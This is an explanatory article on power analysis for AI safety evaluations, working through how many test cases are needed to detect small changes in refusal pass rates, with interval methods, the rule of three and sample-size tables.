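# Power analysis for safety evaluations: how many cases are needed to detect a small change in a pass rate

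## What does a safety pass rate measure, and what does a power calculation need?

Power analysis is a statistical method for working out how much data an experiment needs to reliably detect an effect of a given size. Medical researchers use it to decide how many patients to enrol in a trial. Developers of language models can use it to decide how many test prompts they need to detect that a new version of a model behaves slightly less safely than the old one. The number depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect, how often the developer can accept a wrong conclusion, and what the test score measures.

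Take refusals of harmful requests. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, a language model released in September 2026, the company sent the model requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It then counted the share of prompts to which the response did not help with the harm. Each such prompt is a *case*, and the whole set is the *suite*. One attempt by the model at one case is a *run*, and a tester may run the same case once or many times. The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a run passed. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that the grader judges safe, and the *failure rate* is the remainder. (Engineers at Anthropic, writing about tests of AI agents, use "task" for a case and "trial" for a run.)

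*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a pass rate depends on the model together with how testers try to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. A change to any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 passed 94.67% of the harmful-request test when testers reached it directly, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), and 99.53% with the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. Grading also affects the rate. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, so many responses that actively discouraged drug use still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. If one laboratory reports 99% and another reports 98%, the difference is therefore weak evidence about which model is safer. Comparing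 two versions of a model requires the same kind of cases, the same settings and the same grader for both.

### Why the score moves when the model has not

Even with all of that held fixed, a second test of the same model will usually give a slightly different pass rate. One reason is the choice of cases, since another thousand prompts of the same sort would contain a few more or fewer hard ones. The other is that the model's responses to the same prompt vary between runs. The blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, written for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, traces variability to sampling methods, hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure.

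This second kind of noise can be substantial. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and treats the majority verdict on each prompt as the truth. A single run matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, so whether the model refuses a given prompt is often a matter of probability. The pass rate itself would be off by less than 7.5 points, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel. A small model from 2024 may also be a poor guide to current ones.

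Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts both kinds of noise into one framework. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and the observed score as an estimate of the average score over that population. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For pass/fail outcomes, with *p* the pass rate and *n* the number of independent cases, each run once, it is

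√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With a pass rate of 99% on 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 98.4% to 99.6%. A model with a true pass rate of 99% fails ten cases in a thousand on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

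The standard error formula is unreliable when there are few failures. If a model passes every case, the estimated standard error is zero, which would mean perfect certainty about the pass rate even after five cases.

### These exact cases, or cases like them

Suppose version B fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and version A fails 10. An evaluator could claim only that B does worse on these 1,000 prompts, or more broadly that B does worse on prompts of this kind, including prompts not yet written. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should state which claim they mean. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader universe of similar questions "generalized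 accuracy".

The narrow claim, about these 1,000 prompts, and the broader claim, about all possible prompts, can have different standard errors. If a version always fails the same 1% of possible prompts and never fails any other, rerunning the same 1,000 prompts gives the same score, so the narrow claim has no sampling error. The broader claim still has a standard error of 0.31 points, because a different 1,000 prompts could include more or fewer of the ones it fails. If a version instead has a 1% chance of failing each prompt on every run, all of the noise comes from the runs, and the standard error is 0.31 points for both claims. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires repeated runs.

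On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

For a safety evaluation, the broader claim is usually the one that matters, since users will not type the prompts in the suite. But it rests on a less plausible assumption, that the prompts were drawn at random from a defined population. Hardly anyone draws safety prompts that way. Policy experts write them or collect them from past incidents, and Miller describes his population of questions as hypothetical. Kaur lists having enough cases and having cases that represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment as separate requirements. A pass rate from ten thousand prompts written in one style has a small standard error, but the prompts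 may still miss the way real users phrase things, and a sample-size calculation can't correct for that.

The narrow claim can still be useful, for example when a team keeps a list of specific past failures and wants to know whether any has come back. The calculations from here on concern the wider population of cases, and they assume that the suite is a fair sample of it.

### One point near the ceiling

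The calculations from here on use one example, in which version A passes 99% of cases and version B passes 98%. The difference is one percentage point, or one *point* for short. Unless stated otherwise, the cases are independent, the model runs each case once, and the test is two-sided with a 5% significance level and 80% power (both terms are explained below).

A one-point drop in the pass rate matters more when the pass rate is high. A fall from 50% to 49% raises failures from 500 to 510 in a thousand, an increase of 2%. *Near the ceiling*, where the pass rate is close to 100%, a fall from 99% to 98% doubles failures from 10 in a thousand to 20. If the suite resembles the traffic and a service receives a million harmful requests, version A helps with about 10,000 of them and version B with about 20,000.

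Current models have safety pass rates close to 100%. On claude.ai, Anthropic measured harmless response rates of 99.54% for Claude Fable 5 and 98.54% for Claude Opus 5. These rates differ by one percentage point, but Opus 5's failure rate of 1.46% is more than three times Fable 5's 0.46%.

The variance of a single pass/fail outcome is *p* (1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so a one-point change is easier to detect near 100% than in the middle of the scale. But the changes that matter are also smaller near 100%, which outweighs the benefit of lower variance. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes far more cases when it rises from 1% to 2% than from 10% to 20%, because at the lower rates most of the suite passes under both versions and contributes almost nothing to the comparison.

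### Two ways to be wrong

A release team has to decide from test results whether a new version is less safe than the old one. The team can make two mistakes.

A comparison can raise a false alarm. If two versions are equally safe but the new one gets an unlucky draw of cases, the team may delay a release to investigate a regression that does not exist. The *significance level* is the chance of this mistake that the team accepts in advance. At 5%, one in twenty comparisons between equally safe versions will produce a "significant" difference. In a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, about half of those false alarms will make the new version look safer.

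The team can also miss a real change. A new version may fail twice as often as the old one, but the team ships it because the increase happens not to show up in the sample. *Power* is the chance of detecting a true change of a given size. At 80% power, the team misses one in five real changes of that size.

With a fixed suite, lowering the failure count that triggers an alarm means fewer missed regressions but more false alarms. On 1,000 cases, version A will usually fail between about 4 and 16, and version B between about 11 and 29, so 13 failures could easily come from either. The only way to reduce both errors without changing the design is to add cases, which makes the two ranges overlap less.

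The 5% and 80% figures are conventions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1962 article by the psychologist Jacob Cohen for the custom of calling anything below 80% underpowered. That custom doesn't account for the consequences of releasing a model that helps twice as many people do harm. A safety team could reasonably decide that one miss in five is too many and run more cases, or accept more false alarms because rechecking a result takes little effort.

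To calculate the number of cases needed, a team must specify the significance level, the desired power, the size of the change to detect, and the variance of the scores. For a pass/fail test, estimating the variance mostly requires a guess at the two pass rates. The team must also decide on the design, such as whether both versions face the same cases. If the suite already exists, the team can instead fix the number of cases and solve for the size of the change. The result is the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest change that the suite detects with the stated power.

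The size of the change has to come from a judgement about what matters or from earlier data, not from the result just obtained. Card and colleagues warn against post-hoc power analysis, which calculates power afterwards from the observed difference.

*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own outputs, used a 50-prompt probe to test whether self-training erodes safety. The probe's minimum detectable effect at 80% power was about 11 points, and the change under discussion was about 10. The researchers therefore did not claim either that safety had eroded or that it had not. They were right to be cautious, because "no significant difference" on 50 prompts is compatible with a large loss of safety. They reported only that any change was smaller than roughly 11 points, but even this is slightly too strong, because at 80% power a true change of 11 points would go undetected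 one time in five. A confidence interval around the observed difference would be a safer way to state a bound.

When power is low, statistically significant results also tend to exaggerate the effect. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. When the smaller sample does detect it, the observed preference tends to be well above 65%, because only an exaggerated result can reach significance with so few people. A team that finds a significant regression on a very small suite should expect the true regression to be smaller than the one it measured.

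That paper brought attention to the problem in language processing. It estimated that only 46% of the published accuracy comparisons it examined had adequate power. In one example, which resembles a safety suite, the best system already scored 97.2% on SST-2, a sentiment test of 1,821 items. The minimum detectable effect was about one point, and the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.57 points. Four years later Miller applied power analysis to evaluations of large language models, with a formula that also accounts for repeated runs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarizes his paper for general readers and adds that the calculation may lead researchers to conclude that an evaluation is not worth running on a particular pair of models.

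### Three aims that need different calculations

"Is the new version safe enough?" can mean several questions, and a suite large enough to answer one may be far too small to answer another.

A team may want to bound the failure rate of a single version rather than compare two. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts are enough for a model with a 1% harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of being falsely certified by getting through all of them without a failure.

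Detecting a difference between two versions is much harder than measuring one, because both scores are noisy. The 300 prompts that support a useful statement about one model are too few to compare two reliably. If versions A and B each get a separate draw of 300 prompts, and on average A fails three and B fails six, B will still do as well as A or better about one time in five by luck.

Most release decisions call for evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, or at least no worse by more than an amount fixed in advance, called the *non-inferiority margin*. Failing to find a significant difference does not provide that evidence. Two versions with pass rates near 100% will almost never differ significantly on 20 prompts, so a team that ships unless the test finds a regression is more likely to approve a release when its suite is small. In a non-inferiority test, the team instead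 presumes that the new version is worse by the full margin until the data rule that out, so a suite that is too small holds up the release.

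## What can a smoke test of a few dozen cases establish?

A *smoke test* is a quick check on a few dozen cases, which teams use to catch severe failures before running a full suite. When the true pass rate is close to 100%, a smoke test often finds no failures. For example, a version that passes 99% of cases has a 61% chance of passing all 50 cases in a test. After a score of 100%, the true failure rate could still be zero, 1%, or several percent.

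### The largest failure rate that fits a clean result

Suppose a version fails each case with probability *f*, and the cases are independent. It passes the first case with probability 1 − *f*, the first two with probability (1 − *f*)², and all *n* with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *f* grows, so above some failure rate a clean result becomes implausible. Convention draws the line where the chance is 5%:

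(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A team that sees a version pass all 50 cases can rule out failure rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence. A version that fails 5.8% of cases would pass 50 in a row one time in twenty, and a worse version would do so less often. This upper bound is one-sided, so it doesn't rule out any lower failure rate.

After zero failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. The exact bound *f* satisfies (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very nearly −*f*, so *f* is very nearly 3/*n*.

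*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule is usually credited to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in a 1983 article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Drug companies now use it, at regulators' request, for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

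| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With no failures, the upper bound first drops below 1% at 299 cases. One failure in 50 cases raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%, and a team that allows for one failure needs 473 cases to get below 1%.

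Surgeons have read too much into small series of operations in which a particular harm didn't occur. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The rule gives a bound of 12% for about 25 patients, which is the size of a small smoke test. The paper also points out that a smaller series gives a higher bound because less is known, not because the risk is higher.

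For the same reason, a team shouldn't use the bound as an estimate. Suppose version A has passed a 50-case smoke test, and the team takes 5.8% as its failure rate to be on the safe side. Version B, which fails 2% of cases, would then look like an improvement. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a similar reversal in a screening test for newborns, which had given no false positives in about 13,000 babies. Using the cautious rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate made the danger to a baby who tested positive look smaller, because it put the chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under their best estimate of the rate.

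### Release if every case passes

A team that releases a version only when every case passes is in effect running a significance test. A false alarm means blocking a version that still passes 99% of cases, and the power is the chance of blocking one whose pass rate has fallen to 98%.

| Cases | Blocks an unchanged 99% version | Blocks a 98% version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
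| 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 299 | 95% | 99.8% |

With 50 cases, the team blocks an unchanged version about four times in ten and still releases more than a third of the versions that fail twice as often. Adding cases raises the power, but mostly because the rule then blocks nearly every version. With 299 cases, a run with no failures would support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but a version that passes 99% of cases produces such a run only one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of release, a version would need a failure rate of about 0.075%, or one case in 1,340.

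Teams with such a rule will be tempted to rerun a failed case and accept the second answer. If failures are random from run to run, this defeats the purpose of the test, because a version that fails a case on 2% of runs will pass the rerun 98% of the time and so will rarely stay blocked.

### Why a different threshold doesn't help

A team can reduce false alarms by tolerating a failure or two. On 50 cases, version A fails 0.5 cases on average and version B fails one. If the team blocks a release only at two or more failures, it stops A 9% of the time and B 26% of the time. At three or more, it stops A 1.4% of the time and B 8%. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of falsely detecting a fall in the pass rate, so the team would have to wait for the third failure. The test would then have 8% power, compared with the conventional target of 80%.

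No threshold separates the versions well, because the counts they produce overlap almost completely. The two blocking rates differ by at most 24 points, under the strict rule that blocks at the first failure (63.6% against 39.5%). The score on a 50-case suite also can't change by one point, because each case is worth two points and the possible scores are 100%, 98%, 96% and so on.

These figures overstate what the smoke test can establish, because they treat version A's pass rate of 99% as known. If the team estimated that rate from only another 50 cases, both versions' pass rates have sampling error.

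### Error bars when failures are few

A team can report the score with a two-sided 95% interval instead of using a yes-or-no rule. The most familiar method is the normal approximation, which is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is computed from the observed score, so if every case passes, it is zero and the interval has no width.

There are three common alternatives. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, contains every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate rate if a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a chance below 2.5%. After zero failures, this is the calculation from the start of the section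 with 2.5% in place of 5%, so the upper limit for 50 cases rises from 5.8% to 7.1%.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about the failure rate before the test. If the prior treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, observing *x* failures in *n* cases updates it to a Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

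| Interval for the failure rate | 0 failures in 50 | 1 failure in 50 | 10 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 0.5% to 10.4% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The last three methods agree closely on the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. After one failure, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative failure rates.

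Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation on large samples. The team drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of simulations. With 100 cases, intervals from the normal approximation contained it in only 92.5%. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained it too rarely. If all 50 cases in a test pass, for example, every resample is also 50 passes, so the interval has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on small samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider and contained the true rate more often than they needed to, and Bowyer and colleagues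 recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all pass rates, and only about one in a hundred of the pass rates drawn lies above 99%. Additional simulations with fixed pass rates went up to only 95%. The normal approximation does far worse closer to 100%. With a true pass rate of 99% and 50 cases, the version passes every case 61% of the time. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 39% of the time. Coverage rises to 80% at 300 cases and to about 93% at 1,000. The paper's full title warns against using the method with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but that threshold is too low for safety scores.

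Among the recommended methods, at the same 99% pass rate and 50 cases, Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true pass rate 91% of the time and Clopper-Pearson intervals 99%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss when a version fails two or more cases by bad luck. They then overstate its failure rate, which is less dangerous than understating it. Clopper-Pearson is still the better choice for a team that wants guaranteed coverage, and Kaur also asks for it in her template for reporting clean results.

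Choosing a prior is another difficulty with the Bayesian method. After 20 cases with no failures, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 13.3%. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that statisticians call uninformative can bring this bound arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform prior is also hard to believe, since it gives even odds that the failure rate is above 50%. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge, and illustrate this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, lowers the bound to 0.11%.

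A release team could do the same with the old version's failure rate, and its smoke test would look much more conclusive. But nearly all of the reassurance would come from assuming that the new version resembles the old one, which is what the smoke test is supposed to check.

### How much a clean result should change a team's mind

A clean result is informative only if an unsafe version would have been unlikely to produce one. Kaur tabulates the chance of a clean result, (1 − *f*)ⁿ, for several true failure rates *f* and suite sizes *n*. The table below gives part of her results and adds a column for 50 cases, calculated with the same formula.

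| True failure rate | 50 cases | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A run of 520 cases has about a 0.5% chance of showing no failures if the true failure rate is 1%, and about a 59% chance if the rate is 0.1%. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the failure rate is 0.1%, a team needs 2,995 cases, about ten times as many as when the rate is 1%.

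Kaur uses these numbers to argue that the value of a clean result depends on the failure rate in question and that anyone can calculate that value. She is answering the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, though she accepts the criticisms behind it, such as wide error bars and prompts that don't represent real use. She measures the value by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a clean result is from an acceptable model than from one that fails twice as often. On 520 prompts, the ratio is about 14 if the worse model fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence, but only 1.3 if it fails 0.1% of the time, which is hardly any.

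The ratio also shows how many clean cases are needed for a given strength of evidence. If the worse model fails 1% of cases, it takes 138 clean cases to double the odds that a model is the acceptable one, and 458 to raise them tenfold. At 0.1%, it takes 1,386 and 4,602. The evidence needed depends on the stakes. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur calculates that the odds must rise a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean cases at 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

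Kaur's argument is right, but strong clean results are rare near the failure rates where they would be most useful. The acceptable model in her 1% comparison fails 0.5% of the time, so it fails 2.6 of 520 prompts on average and passes all of them only 7% of the time. A team will usually see a few failures, but these don't necessarily count against the model. The worse model would fail about five prompts on average, so even a result with one failure favours the acceptable model, as Kaur notes. A team should therefore consider how many failures there were, not just whether there were any.

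A clean result on 50 cases is 1.66 times as likely from version A as from version B. A team that began with even odds would lower its probability that it is testing B, the worse version, from 50% to 38%. For a clean result to be ten times as likely from A as from B, the test would need 227 cases, and A would pass all of them only 10% of the time.

### The breakages that a smoke test does catch

Smoke tests are good at detecting large falls in the pass rate. Suppose a team wants its alarm to go off less than 2.5% of the time for an unchanged version that passes 99% of cases. The alarm must then require at least two failures on 20 cases, three on 50, or four on 100. The last column gives the pass rate at which the alarm has an 80% chance of going off for a new version.

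| Cases | Failures that trigger the alarm | False alarms at 99% | Pass rate caught with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 85.8% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 91.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 94.6% |

On 50 cases, the three-failure alarm catches a version whose pass rate has dropped to 90% about 89% of the time, and one that has dropped to 80% almost always. It would immediately catch a training run that wiped out most refusals, or a configuration error that disabled a safety filter that most refusals depended on.

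A smoke test can miss some serious faults. If an engineer accidentally dropped the claude.ai system prompt from Claude Fable 5.1, the model's failure rate on Anthropic's harmful-request test would rise from about 0.5% to 5.3%, and a test of 50 such cases would trigger the alarm only about half of the time. A fault confined to one topic can also go undetected. A 50-case sample spread evenly over the test's 16 policy areas has three or four cases in each. If the model stopped refusing all requests in one area, those cases would be just enough to trigger the alarm. If it stopped refusing only half of them, the team would expect one or two failures and would probably release the version.

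## How many cases are needed to detect a one-point change between two versions?

A team needs about 2,300 cases per version to distinguish a 99% pass rate from a 98% pass rate if it tests each version on a separate sample. It may have to use separate samples if it has only a published score for the old version, or if it has retired the old prompts because they leaked into training data. Testing both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer cases.

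### Deriving the number

The team measures two pass rates and subtracts one from the other. Because the cases are separate, luck in one score has no connection with luck in the other, so the variances add up. With *n* cases per version, the standard error of the difference is

√( [ *p*A (1 − *p*A) + *p*B (1 − *p*B) ] / *n* ).

On 1,000 cases each, the standard error is 0.31 points for version A, 0.44 points for version B and 0.54 points for the difference.

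The team then sets a threshold and reports a change if the observed difference exceeds it in either direction. If the versions are equally safe, the team should report a change only 5% of the time. For a normal distribution, this puts the threshold 1.96 standard errors from zero. If version B really is one point worse, the team should report a change 80% of the time. A normally distributed quantity is higher than its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so the threshold must be 0.84 standard errors below the true difference.

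Both conditions hold if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Miller derives his more general formula with the same two steps. Setting *p*A − *p*B equal to that many standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [ *p*A (1 − *p*A) + *p*B (1 − *p*B) ] / (*p*A − *p*B)².

Here *z*₁ is 1.96, for the significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84, for the power. The square of their sum, 7.85, increases if the team wants a lower chance of error. The square brackets contain the noise from one case of each version. The denominator is the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many cases.

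For versions A and B, the noise term is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared change is 0.0001. The required sample size is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or 2,316 cases per version and 4,632 in total. On average, version A will fail 23 of its cases and version B will fail 46. The standard error of the difference is 0.36 points and the threshold is 0.70 points, so the team reports a regression if B fails at least 17 more cases than A.

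Power calculators may give slightly different answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, used the program G\*Power to plan its sample. G\*Power gave 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, while the formula above gives 794. The results differ because some calculators set the threshold using the average of the two pass rates, since the rates are equal if there is no change. That method gives 796 for the sycophancy study and 2,319 for versions A and B.

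### Stricter and looser error rates

The number of cases for a fall from 99% to 98% depends on the chosen error rates as follows:

| Test at the 5% level | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 2,316 | 3,100 | 3,834 |
| One-sided | 1,824 | 2,527 | 3,193 |

Raising power from 80% to 90% halves the share of one-point falls the team misses, but it takes a third more cases. 90% is the better choice if writing and grading another 800 prompts is a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a model that fails twice as often.

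A one-sided test checks only for a fall in the pass rate. It needs 21% fewer cases than a two-sided test, but only because it raises the chance that an unchanged version looks significantly worse from 2.5% to 5%. A team that would act only on a fall can reasonably use a one-sided test, as long as it decides to do so before seeing the results.

Some teams report a regression only if the observed fall in the pass rate is both statistically significant and at least as large as the fall they planned to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for AI agents, defines a regression this way and claims that the test keeps its planned power. That claim is wrong when the true fall equals the planned one, because the observed fall will be smaller than the true one about half of the time, so the power cannot be much above 50%. A team that wants to ignore trivial changes should set the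 minimum observed fall well below the change it is trying to detect.

### How the starting pass rate changes the answer

The formula shows how much the starting pass rate matters for a one-point fall:

| Fall in pass rate | Cases per version | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% to 98.5% | 1,551 | 8 | 23 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,316 | 23 | 46 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,155 | 408 | 489 |
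| 90% to 89% | 14,749 | 1,475 | 1,622 |
| 50% to 49% | 39,237 | 19,619 | 20,011 |

The change is one point in every row, so the difference in the number of cases needed depends only on the noise term. That term is 0.0295 for the fall from 99% to 98% and 0.4999 for the fall from 50% to 49%.

Capability tests usually have scores further from 100%, and one-point gaps on them are hard to establish even with very large suites. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results and uses it to reanalyse nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Llama 3 70B scored 83.6% and Nemotron-4 340B scored 82.6%. Detecting that gap with separate questions would take about 22,000 questions per model. The gap was not significant after Chandrahas corrected for the 36 pairwise comparisons that a ranking of nine models implies. (The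 models did answer the same questions, but only their total scores were public, so he had to treat the samples as separate.)

A safety team faces the same problem of multiple comparisons if it tests each policy area separately. With 16 areas and a 5% significance level for each, an unchanged version would often trigger a false alarm in at least one area. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 16. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% then takes about 4,250 cases per version in each area, or 68,000 cases per version overall.

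Proportional changes behave in the opposite way, as the numbers for a doubling of the failure rate show:

| Failure rate doubles | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 197 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,316 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

When the failure rate *f* is small, the noise term *f* (1 − *f*) is close to *f* itself. For a doubling from *f* to 2*f*, the formula becomes 7.85 × 3*f* / *f*², or about 23.5/*f* cases per version. At that size, the old version would be expected to fail about 23 or 24 cases and the new one about 47, however rare failures are. A team that wants to detect a doubling therefore needs to run enough cases to expect about 70 failures across both versions.

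Standard measures of effect size can hide this. Many power calculators use Cohen's *h*, which is twice the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates. Researchers conventionally call an *h* of 0.2 "small", and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that detecting it takes about 393 observations per group. If a version passes 99% of cases, an *h* of 0.2 is a fall to 96%, which means four times as many failures. A fall to 98% has an *h* of only 0.08. A safety team should therefore state the change it wants to detect as a pair of pass rates.

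### Falls are harder to detect than rises

Detecting a half-point fall from a 99% pass rate takes 7,747 cases per version, while detecting a half-point rise takes 4,671. The rise takes fewer cases because an improved version produces fewer failures, which makes its score less noisy. The rise also halves the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, while the fall increases it by only half, to 1.5%.

Kaur calculates the number for the rise, because safety reports often include claims that the rate of harmful responses has been halved. She finds that detecting it takes 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test and 3,679 with a one-sided test. A laboratory that builds a suite of this size to demonstrate an improvement may miss an equally large regression. With 4,670 prompts per model and a two-sided test, the power to detect a half-point fall is only about 59%.

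### Guessing the pass rates in advance

The team has to guess the two pass rates to use the formula, because it hasn't measured them yet. A bad guess has little effect on the number of cases needed when the rates are near 50%, but a large effect when they are near 100%. If the team plans for a fall from 99% to 98% but the true fall is from 98% to 97%, it needs 3,823 cases per version, and the 2,316 it planned for give only 59% power.

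A pilot test gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. Three failures in 300 cases suggest a pass rate of 99%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 97.1% to 99.8%. Past results on a large suite are a better guide. Without them, the team can plan for the lowest pass rate it considers plausible and accept that it may run more cases than necessary.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning to detect the smallest change that would alter the decision. If a team would release the new version even after a one-point fall in the pass rate, it doesn't need a suite that can detect a fall that small.

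### What a suite of fixed size can detect

To find the minimum detectable effect of an existing suite, the team can rearrange the formula:

*p*A − *p*B = 2.80 × √( [ *p*A (1 − *p*A) + *p*B (1 − *p*B) ] / *n* ).

The unknown *p*B appears on both sides of the formula, so the team has to solve a quadratic equation or repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. For example, suppose each version is run on 500 cases and the old pass rate is 99%. If the team assumes that the new version's score is as noisy as the old one's, the smallest detectable drop is 1.8 points. But a version with a pass rate of 97.2% has a noisier score, and putting that rate into the formula raises the smallest detectable drop to 2.4 points. After a few more rounds, it settles at 2.7 points.

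| Cases per version | Smallest detectable fall from 99% | New pass rate | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 points | 90.2% | 9.8 times |
| 200 | 5.2 points | 93.8% | 6.2 times |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 96.3% | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 97.3% | 2.7 times |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 97.9% | 2.1 times |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 98.4% | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 98.6% | 1.4 times |

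If the pass rate falls from 99% to 98%, a team that runs a different set of 1,000 cases on each version has only about a 45% chance of detecting the change. Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, but his calculation is for a three-point difference between two models that answer the same questions, with scores spread over the whole scale.

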